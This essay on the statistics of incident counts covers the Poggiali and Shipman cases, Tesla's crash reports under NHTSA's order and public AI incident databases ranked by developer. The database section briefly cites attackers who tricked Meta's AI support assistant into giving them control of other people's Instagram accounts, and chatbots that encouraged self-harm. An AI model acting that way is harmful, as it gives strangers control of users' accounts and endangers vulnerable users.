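The defence experts also pointed to the recorded times of death, many of which fell at shift handovers or just after midnight. Poggiali usually clocked in an hour early and often stayed late, so she would have been present for more of these entries, but that should have raised the count in both zones. Gill adds that Poggiali worked the most hours, but she comes fifth out of nine in the prosecution's table.

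Some explanations could apply to only one zone. A conscientious nurse may notice a death that a colleague would leave for the next shift to find. Managers may have given Poggiali sicker patients, but neither side had data on how ill the patients in each zone were. The choice of zones may also have exaggerated the gap. She nearly always worked in one of the ward's four sectors, but the experts also counted deaths in the sector next to it, arguing that she could have slipped in unnoticed. Dotto and colleagues suspect that the experts may have tried several groupings before choosing this one, which would be a form of post hoc testing.

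Their own statistical model covers 3,885 hospital stays and adjusts for patients' age and sector. Each additional shift that Poggiali worked in a patient's sector was associated with about 18% lower odds of dying. This is weaker evidence in her favour than it seems, because the model leaves out how long each patient stayed. Patients who die early are there for fewer of any nurse's shifts, so the model could show lower odds even for a nurse who killed patients.

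The model also includes a variable for whether she was working in the same zone when a patient's death was recorded. Its effect was not statistically significant, but this is not evidence in her favor. The variable can equal 1 only for patients who died, so the model cannot meaningfully estimate its effect.

The ward's overall mortality is a better argument for her innocence. If she had caused 90 of the 572 deaths, mortality would have been almost a fifth higher than without her. The local health authority's medical director compared the ward with similar ones in Faenza and Ravenna and reported no significant difference. But the share of admitted patients who died rose from 13.5% in her first year to 16.1% in her second, although Dotto and colleagues describe the two years as alike. Deaths fell after she left, but so did admissions, because the publicity had damaged the hospital's reputation.

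The authors also use Bayes' rule to show how little the death rates prove. They assume that a killer would produce such figures with probability 0.99 and an innocent nurse with probability 0.001. If one nurse in a million is a killer, the probability of guilt is then about 0.1%. They go on to say that even a starting probability of 2% would rise only to 2.08%, which is a mistake. It would rise to about 95%. (The 2.08% is the overall probability of seeing such figures, whether or not the nurse is guilty.)

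### The potassium test and the acquittals

The prosecution needed evidence that somebody had killed Calderoni, and Tagliaro supplied it. He measured potassium in the fluid of her eye 56 hours after death and calculated from it that the level had been fatal when she died. Potassium in the eye rises naturally after death, at a rate that varies widely from person to person. Tagliaro based his rate on 67 bodies, only three of them women over 55. Dotto and colleagues used data from one of his later papers to estimate the level 56 hours after a death without poisoning. The 95% range was 9.7 to 21.8 millimoles per litre, which includes Calderoni's level of 19.

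A court in Ravenna sentenced Poggiali to life imprisonment in March 2016 for Calderoni's murder, dismissing the defence's statistical evidence as theoretical. Appeal judges acquitted her in 2017 and again in 2019, but the Supreme Court annulled both acquittals. In December 2020 a court sentenced her to 30 years for the murder of another patient, Massimo Montanari, after a trial that relied mainly on the death rates. A court in Bologna acquitted her of both murders in October 2021, and the Supreme Court cleared her in January 2023.

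Nobody has fully explained the excess deaths in Poggiali's zone. They were a good reason to investigate, but the investigation produced no reliable evidence of murder.

### A running score for Shipman

Shipman was a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester. A jury convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, mostly older women. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a review by Professor Richard Baker, who compared the number of deaths Shipman had certified at patients' homes or in his surgery with the number expected from other local GPs. Among patients aged 65 or over, Shipman had certified 224 more deaths than expected, almost exactly the number of confirmed victims in that age group.

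That comparison used data from his whole career. To find out when someone could have raised the alarm, the inquiry's statisticians applied a sequential test, a method factories had used since the Second World War to detect when a production line went wrong. The test accounts for repeated looks at the data, which would otherwise eventually make even an ordinary doctor look suspicious by chance.

The first step is to calculate the expected number of deaths, E, from local death rates and the age and sex of the doctor's patients. Next comes the observed number, O. If the test is looking for a doctor whose patients die at twice the normal rate, the running score is

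score = O × ln 2 − E = 0.693 × O − E,

with O and E added up from the start of monitoring. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Lucy and Aitken proposed for nurses, with the suspect's rate fixed in advance at double the normal one. A normal year with 10 deaths expected and 10 observed lowers the score by 3.1. A year with 20 deaths raises it by 3.9.

The last step is to choose a threshold before looking at the results. For this test it is approximately

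threshold = ln((1 − β) ÷ α),

where α is the chance of a false alarm for a normal doctor and β is the chance of clearing a doctor whose patients die at twice the normal rate. If both are 1%, the threshold is 4.6. If both are 1 in 10,000, it is 9.2, and if both are 1 in a million, it is 13.8. The following invented doctor crosses these thresholds in the second, third and fourth years.

| Year | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Running score |
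|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 21 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 15.5 |

A stricter threshold delays the discovery of a real offender but spares innocent doctors. If 27,000 normal GPs each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 270 would come under suspicion. If the chance were 1 in a million, probably none would.

Monitoring deaths among Shipman's female patients alone would have raised an alarm in 1985, after about 40 murders, according to *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024). He had probably killed more by then, since Spiegelhalter and Best describe a woman killed in January 1986 as his 65th victim. Stopping him in 1985 would have saved well over 100 lives, but nobody was collecting death rates for individual GPs at the time. The statisticians also ran this test knowing that Shipman was a killer, and the test could not show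 how many innocent doctors would also have set off an alarm.

### The other doctors who crossed the threshold

The inquiry therefore commissioned a trial on real records. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) studied 1,009 GPs in five parts of England from 1993 to 1999. They linked registered deaths to GPs' patient lists, mainly through patients' NHS numbers (Digital Health, *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work*, 2003). Even after adjustment for age, the GPs' death rates varied more than 30-fold, so a test that treated all innocent doctors as alike would have raised far too many alarms.

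The researchers therefore estimated the normal variation between doctors and measured each doctor's yearly result in standard deviations from the expected level. They also allowed for the number of doctors when setting the alarm threshold. Marshall, Best and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units* (2004). Their method is based on the false discovery rate, the proportion of alarms that are false.

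On a chart designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations, 33 GPs, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. On a chart designed to detect an increase of four, Shipman and 11 others did. According to Spiegelhalter's evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), all 11 crossed it before Shipman.

The alarm for Shipman also came much later than 1985. Edile Murdoch, a neonatologist, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that it would have come about 18 months before people raised concerns about him. It was late partly because the records began only in 1993, and partly because the stricter chart's score rises only in years when deaths are more than two standard deviations above normal, half the increase it is meant to detect. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003), Shipman had about 10 excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations. By 1998 his excess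 was 6.6 standard deviations.

Health authorities investigated the 11 other doctors confidentially. Five of them worked in West Sussex, where their patients died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the county's rate, after adjustment for age and sex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) found that 37% of these deaths had occurred in nursing homes and similar private institutions, compared with 22% across the county. Among the five, GPs with more deaths in these institutions had higher overall death rates. The rates were most likely high because these doctors looked after many nursing-home residents.

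Two experienced GPs also read the notes of 153 dead patients. In 39 cases, neither was confident they would have signed the death certificate. Only 23% of those patients had a medical history that fitted the recorded cause of death, compared with 84% of the others. If the police had already suspected one of the doctors of murder, these figures could have looked damning. Billett and colleagues attributed them to poor record-keeping and found no evidence of bad care.

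That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The reviewers knew the purpose of the review and whose patients they were reading about, and they had no notes from other GPs' patients for comparison. Billett and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. They also warn that a high death rate in nursing homes may itself result from poor care, so the location of the deaths does not fully explain them.

### From an alarm to an inquiry

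At the rate found in the trial, the stricter chart would flag about 320 of the 27,000 GPs in England and Wales over seven years, and hardly any of them would be murderers. Each would need an investigation, and Billett and colleagues found their own investigation slow and expensive even though it covered only one year for each doctor. But the chart did narrow a group of more than 1,000 doctors to 12, including the group's only known murderer.

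Poggiali's figures would have justified a similar inquiry into how ill her patients were and how managers had assigned her work. The prosecution's experts instead told the court that her presence had caused the deaths. A confidential inquiry would also have spared her the newspaper stories about a serial killer, which appeared long before any court tested the statistics.

Monitoring can fail to detect a murderer, too. A GP who doubles the expected 10 deaths a year would quickly stand out if monitored alone. If those deaths were pooled with those of four colleagues who each had the expected 10, the practice would record 60 deaths instead of 50, and the running score for a doubled rate would fall by 8.4 a year. British patients now register with a practice instead of an individual GP, which makes such a killer harder to find.

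The same methods have exposed poor care in hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a programme that has monitored English hospitals since 2007 and covers 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to the paper, the programme was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

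In his written statement, Spiegelhalter proposed applying a monitoring system to the records of the Chester neonatal unit where Letby worked, from five years before she joined until after she left. This would show whether and when adverse events became unusually frequent, without anyone having to decide which were suspicious. Doctors would still have to examine individual cases to find out why.

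## Tesla: crash reports and one car maker's driver-assistance system

Since 2021, American car makers have had to report crashes that meet criteria the regulator fixed in advance. Nobody has to decide whether a crash looks suspicious, as doctors had to do with deaths on the nurses' wards. The reports form a national record of crashes involving automated driving, broken down by company. But the record contains only the crashes that manufacturers learn about, whereas the registers in the Poggiali and Shipman cases listed every death. Tesla learns about its crashes in a way that many of its rivals do not.

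### What car makers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. It covers driverless cars and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has sold two Level 2 systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) can do more, including driving in cities, but despite its name it still needs a driver to supervise it.

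A manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was serious enough. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), a crash originally qualified if it resulted in a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a tow-away, or if it involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 dropped the tow-away criterion for Level 2 systems but kept it for driverless cars, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

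The order names 106 companies. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep the rules as they are while it plans a permanent regulation. A company must report a crash within five days of receiving "notice" of it. Notice can come from the car itself, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and it counts even if the company has not verified it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* criticises this rule because a manufacturer that collects no crash data from its cars can say it never received notice.

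### The counts

By 15 May 2022, NHTSA had received reports of 392 crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10, according to InsideEVs' *NHTSA Shares ADAS Crash Data*.

Tesla's share has since grown from 70% to about 85%. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) combines all the published files, without duplicates, and arrives at 3,763 Tesla crashes by July 2026. That leaves roughly 660 for all other manufacturers together. Tesla had 826 crashes in the first half of 2026, compared with 476 in the first half of 2025. The 2025 amendment cannot explain the increase, because it narrowed the triggers. (Electrek still lists tow-aways among them.)

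Tesla had 236 crashes in July, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*), exceeding the May 2026 record of 207. Figures for recent months are provisional, since a single later batch of reports had added 139 crashes to the May total.

### Why Tesla dominates

The number of cars explains less of this than one might expect. NHTSA's October 2025 investigation of FSD covers about 2.9 million Teslas. Americans bought about 15.7 million new cars of the 2025 model year, and Level 2 assistance was available in roughly half of them, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026). Even if some buyers did not choose the option, other manufacturers probably put more Level 2 cars on the road in that one year than Tesla has in total.

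Tesla's drivers may use their system far more than other companies' drivers use theirs. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, believes Tesla has more assisted miles than any other manufacturer. Nobody can check this from the crash reports, because the order does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel.

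The remaining factor is that some car makers learn of a larger share of their crashes than others do. Teslas usually send crash data to the company over the mobile network. Most of the rivals that NHTSA questioned during its Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers to report crashes. CarExpert reports that, for the first 392 crashes, manufacturers cited data sent by the car 258 times and complaints or claims 139 times.

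Ford's experience shows how much a company can miss that way. In early 2024, two Fords using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second after a month, when federal investigators called. Its cars transmit data, but not whether an airbag has gone off, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the NTSB concludes that the completeness of the Level 2 data "cannot be assured". Ford took weeks to hear about two fatal crashes, so it has probably never heard about many less serious ones.

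NHTSA has warned about this since its first summary. It writes that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry "may report a higher number of crashes than a manufacturer with limited access".

An invented example shows how usage and detection combine. Suppose every Level 2 system has one reportable crash per 5 million miles.

| | Maker A | All other makers |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the system | 3 million | 15 million |
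| Miles per car with the system on | 5,000 | 500 |
| Total miles with the system on | 15 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Reportable crashes | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that the maker hears about | 90% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 2,700 | 450 |
| Reports per million cars | 900 | 30 |
| Reports per billion miles | 180 | 60 |

Maker A files 86% of the reports, close to Tesla's real share, although its system is exactly as safe as the others. The system seems 30 times as dangerous per car and still seems three times as dangerous per mile, which is the ratio between the two detection shares. Even if the other makers' systems were twice as dangerous as A's, those makers would file only 120 reports per billion miles, and their systems would still look safer.

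The numbers in the example are guesses. They show only that an 85% share is compatible with Tesla being equally safe, somewhat safer or considerably less safe.

In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to make companies report their monthly mileage. NHTSA declined in May, saying the order is an early-warning system not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a particular company. The carmakers' alliance also says the data are unfit for statistical comparison, but concludes that Level 2 reporting should end. That conclusion does not follow, because a report about a single crash can lead investigators to a defect even when the totals are useless for ranking companies.

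### Complaints after publicity: Toyota

A manufacturer that depends on complaints will receive more of them when its cars are in the news. The best-known example is Toyota in 2009–10. In August 2009 a Lexus, one of Toyota's brands, sped out of control near San Diego and killed four people. Toyota recalled millions of cars that autumn because floor mats could trap the accelerator, and another 2.3 million in January 2010 because the pedal itself could stick.

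Complaints to NHTSA then surged. By late January 2010, complainants had blamed 21 deaths since 2000 on unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The total reached 34 in mid-February, 52 in early March and 89 in late May. It rose because people were only now reporting older crashes or connecting them with the accelerator, not because the cars had become four times as deadly. The 13 deaths added by mid-February, for instance, came from crashes going back to 2005.

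Many drivers suspected the electronics, so NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronic throttle. In February 2011, after ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. NHTSA also read the crash recorders of several dozen cars and found that in most cases the driver had not braked, which suggested that many had pressed the wrong pedal. Publicity had inflated the number of reports, but the floor mats and sticking pedals were real defects, and in 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case over misleading the public about them.

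In a similar case in June 2026, a Tesla in Texas ran into a house and killed a grandmother, and early suspicion fell on its driver-assistance software. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026). Under NHTSA's order, a manufacturer must report such a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver had since taken over.

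One advantage of Tesla's automatic data is that a car transmits an airbag signal whether or not Tesla is in the news. Public knowledge of the fatal crashes depends more on publicity. Tesla has crash descriptions withheld as confidential business information in 99.9% of its reports, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert therefore compares the time, place and vehicle in Tesla's reports with local news stories to identify individual fatal crashes. The search is still producing results, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three found by November.

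This search also focuses on one suspect, but unlike the look-back reviews in hospitals, it does not raise Tesla's official count, because the crashes were already in NHTSA's files. It does raise the number of news stories that link a death to Tesla, and the public databases that count AI failures by developer draw on these stories.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's main investigation of Autopilot began in 2021 with 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2022 the agency widened the investigation to cover how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive. By the time the agency closed it in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

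The agency studied 446 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2022, in detail, using video, event recorders and data logs. The other 510 had come in under the general order between August 2022 and August 2023. For those it relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with video or logs for only some of them. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how it sorted them all:

| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
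|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Kept** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| A test version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
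| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |

The investigators discarded more than half of the crashes, including 16 of the 29 fatal ones. Counting every allegation would have more than doubled the number of fatal crashes, from 13 to 29. The hospital doctors who drew up the list against de Berk applied no comparable filter.

The sorting was still unblinded, because the investigators knew every car was a Tesla and had suspicions about it. They also drew the three main categories from the same crashes they then counted. They asked other manufacturers for crash information, but their analysis has no matching table for those companies. The 467 crashes therefore cannot show that Autopilot crashed more often than rival systems. NHTSA acknowledges this, writing that it "did not rely on a simplistic crash rate comparison".

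It looked instead at what had happened in each crash. In 109 of the frontal crashes, there was enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. This was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake until the last second, if at all.

These figures are good evidence that the drivers were not paying attention, but they cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw a parked fire engine and braked in time. The 82% therefore cannot show how often people stop watching the road while using Autopilot, or whether drivers of other makes stop watching less often.

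### Evidence that did not depend on counts

NHTSA's strongest evidence against Tesla came from driving Teslas and rival cars and comparing how each system kept the driver involved. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and if the driver persisted, automatic steering switched off. The rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part and the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver's attention with a system that people could use very freely.

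The comparison also helps explain 55 crashes in the detailed analysis in which drivers had apparently switched off automatic steering without realising it, while the car went on controlling its speed. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. The carmakers' alliance wants to shorten the reporting window from 30 seconds to five, which could drop the other 12 from the record.

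More thorough reporting by Tesla cannot change how the steering works, and anyone with the cars can repeat the test. But NHTSA chose what to compare after it already suspected Tesla, and how much attention a system should require of drivers is partly a matter of judgement. The comparison also doesn't show how many additional crashes the design caused.

Other car makers also have inattentive drivers. When the NTSB examined the two BlueCruise crashes, it found that Ford's driver-monitoring camera restarted its warning timer after even a brief glance at the road. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. If investigators had searched as hard for Ford crashes from 2021 as they did for Tesla crashes, they might have assembled a Ford case series too, though a smaller one if BlueCruise drivers covered fewer miles.

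In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about 2 million, to add stronger warnings through a software update. It accepted that the existing controls might not prevent misuse. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), concludes that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The design comparison and the detailed crash reconstructions support that conclusion, which would hold even if Tesla's rivals had failed to report hundreds of similar crashes.

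### Investigations since 2024

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and on the same day opened another into whether the recall had worked. It has also investigated FSD, where the evidence so far is more about particular kinds of failure than overall numbers.

In October 2024, NHTSA began to examine FSD crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026 because the system had failed to detect the conditions or had not warned the driver until just before the crash. NHTSA's summary lists only seven reports under the general order, which is too few to estimate a crash rate, but engineers can use them to decide what to test.

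A second FSD investigation began on 9 October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million cars, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). It concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an audit of compliance with the general order, listed as *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Electrek says that Tesla is under investigation for how it reports crashes.

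NHTSA's investigation of Smart Summon shows that a cluster is easier to judge when investigators know how much a feature has been used. Smart Summon lets owners call their parked cars to them. The agency found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, but owners had used the feature millions of times. Almost all the crashes caused only minor damage, and nobody was hurt. The agency closed the case in April 2026, Electrek reports.

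### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes its own crash rates, as miles driven per crash, and claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's newsletter, disputes this claim and argues that the rate has been getting worse.

Tesla's crash data are incomplete. A car cannot transmit crash data if it has no mobile signal or if the impact destroys its antenna. Even with a working connection, Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. It also found Autopilot crashes, some severe, that Tesla's cars had never reported.

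Tesla's incidents are therefore probably undercounted in the federal record, though its rivals' may be undercounted more. Because of the 18% figure, comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-recorded crashes of other cars would make Tesla look more than five times as safe, even if its cars were no safer.

Road type is another problem, because crashes are less frequent per mile on highways. Suppose that any car, with or without FSD, has 0.2 airbag crashes per million highway miles and 0.6 per million miles on other roads. If people driving themselves do 30% of their miles on highways, they average 0.48 crashes per million miles, or one every 2.1 million. Tesla's reports put the highway share of FSD miles at 64% in November 2025, which would give FSD an average of one crash every 2.9 million miles. FSD would seem to let people drive 40% further between crashes, even though it had no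 effect on the crash rate on either type of road.

The same confounding can also make Tesla look worse. By October 2026, the highway share of FSD miles had fallen to 58%. In the example, that change alone would shorten the distance between crashes to 2.7 million miles, making FSD seem about 7% worse. This may explain some of the decline that Motorhead describes. But it cannot be the main reason for the rise in crash numbers, because Tesla's airbag crashes increased on both kinds of road. In January to September they were up 160% on highways, to 536, and 186% elsewhere, to 414. Those counts also mix Autopilot with FSD, and Tesla withholds the software version, so nobody outside the company can use them to calculate a crash rate for FSD alone.

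A comparison with the average American driver adds two more confounders. The average American car is over twelve years old, and cars that old often lack the automatic emergency braking that newer cars, including Teslas, have. Teenagers and very old people crash more often per mile than middle-aged drivers, and they probably make up a smaller share of the people who pay for FSD than of drivers overall. Some of the software's apparent benefit therefore comes from the car and the driver.

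Comparing the same Teslas with FSD on and off would remove the effect of the car's age and much of the effect of the driver's age. Tesla would still have to separate the miles by road type, weather and time of day, because drivers may switch the system off when conditions become difficult. Tesla has most of the data needed, but outsiders cannot check its mileage figures.

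## Public incident databases: counting AI failures by developer

Most AI companies are not subject to a rule like NHTSA's crash-reporting order, so people who want to compare how often their systems fail use public databases. Volunteers and software compile these mainly from news stories. The databases cover systems ranging from warehouse robots to chatbots, and many entries name the company behind the failure, which makes it easy to rank developers by number of incidents. Such a ranking depends on which failures journalists heard about and which companies they named.

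### How the three databases get their entries

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, submit news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and editors decide which of them describe an incident. By mid-2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the submissions, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some also use keyword searches and alerts.

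The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated system called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident if it led to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or unrelated news. By mid-2026, the monitor had listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event can be counted as a second incident.

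The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 entries, all from the AIID, by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The project's staff have spot-checked the results but have not yet finished validating them systematically. Because the entries are the same, a pattern in the tracker does not independently confirm a pattern in the AIID.

### From an event to an "alleged developer"

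The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the AIID's rules. One of its examples is an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. Suppose a contributor submits an article about the motion.

An editor who receives an article first searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it as another report, and would add a later lawsuit or apology the same way. If the event is new, the editor checks that it is specific, that it caused harm or nearly did, and that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without AI. A motion with invented citations qualifies once a lawyer files it, but normally would not if the firm had caught the errors in a private draft.

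The editor then fills in separate fields for the alleged developer, who built the system, and the alleged deployer, who used it (here, the law firm). The editor may name a developer only if a source identifies the AI tool, and must not guess from a tool's popularity or the law firm's clients. If no source identifies the tool, the editor can enter a general class such as "generative AI developers". If a later article identifies it, an editor can add the company. The same mistake therefore counts against a particular developer only if somebody reveals whose tool it was.

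Other researchers apply the labels differently. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts only Meta. When one company builds a product on another's AI model, the paper attributes the product's failures to the company that provides or deploys the product, not to the model's developer.

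### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harmful event must pass through before it appears in a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record must exist, and it must reach someone willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

Some failures enter incident databases easily, such as a shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media. Others may never appear there. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. The harm is real, but no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it.

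Small differences between developers add up over the six stages. Suppose a well-known and a little-known developer each cause 10,000 harmful events.

| Stage | Well-known: share passing | Events left | Little-known: share passing | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Attribution to AI | 60% | 3,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Recording | 80% | 2,400 | 70% | 1,400 |
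| Disclosure | 10% | 240 | 7% | 98 |
| Capture by the database | 50% | 120 | 40% | 39 |
| Within the definition | 90% | 108 | 90% | 35 |

The well-known developer has three times as many entries, although both developers caused equal harm and no stage favours its events by more than 43%. The editors treated both alike in the last stage, so fair editing could not have prevented the difference.

### What a raw count mixes

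The number of entries for a developer is the product of three quantities:

entries = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the database.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, incidents in the AI Incident Database involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell by 91%. It is hard to tell whether AI did less harm for each dollar spent, a smaller share of the harm reached the database, or both.

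Trout and colleagues expect public interest in AI to bias reporting upward, and expect individual failures to attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. When they added lawsuits and company disclosures to the incidents and used a broader measure of use, the ratio still fell by about 80%. But company disclosures are also biased, because a company that invests more in detecting misuse will find and report more of it.

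A developer's openness can also add directly to its incident count. One AIID entry that Mengesha and colleagues examined came from OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, so there could be no such entry about Gemini. Companies seldom volunteer this kind of information. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies had reported only 33 in their filings to investors.

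### Counts by developer

Those 1,901 incidents come from one of the largest recent counts. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC. After removing hazards and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about such harms, so they kept only incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and that had filed both before and after the incident.

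Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Alphabet was involved in at least 165 of the 378 system failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems) dated 2024 to 2026.

OpenAI is not among the 1,901 companies because the study excluded private ones. In the wider data, Allmendinger and colleagues link more incidents to OpenAI than to Meta, Tesla or any other company with filings except Alphabet. Among private companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X rank next after OpenAI.

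Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, identified the companies in this study, including its own developer, Anthropic. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. But the classification was unblinded, because the model had to read the company names.

The best usage figures are for chatbots. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million by that December, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. Over 2024 and 2025, OpenAI received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services. If all chatbots were equally safe and their incidents equally well reported, OpenAI should still have most of the chatbot incidents, so its high position in the ranking is no evidence that ChatGPT is unusually dangerous.

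Nor is it evidence that ChatGPT is safe. Suppose OpenAI had 60% of chatbot use and 75% of recorded chatbot incidents. Its incident rate would then appear to be twice that of the other developers combined:

(75 ÷ 60) ÷ (25 ÷ 40) = 2.

A real difference could produce this ratio, but so could journalists and contributors finding twice as large a share of OpenAI's failures.

The available counts can't be used to calculate even incidents per user, because they don't match the usage figures. Alphabet's incidents go back to 2016 and involve products as different as search and chatbots, so dividing them by the number of Gemini users would make no sense. Web traffic doesn't capture the use of OpenAI's models in other businesses' products. Weekly users are also a poor measure of exposure, since one person may ask a single question while another talks to a chatbot for hours.

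### Whether notoriety attracts more entries

Contributors and news-monitoring software add failures by any company to the three databases, so a developer's rivals have entries too. The list against Lucia de Berk, by contrast, began with one suspect.

Fame can make a developer's failures more likely to be recorded, a bias called differential ascertainment. After one shocking failure, a journalist may look for other incidents involving the same product, and people may come forward with older experiences. Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) may then notice more stories about that company. Because a few people make most of the submissions, their interests could affect the counts. Sources may also name a famous chatbot but call an obscure one just "an AI tool".

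Repeated coverage can inflate the OECD monitor's totals. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

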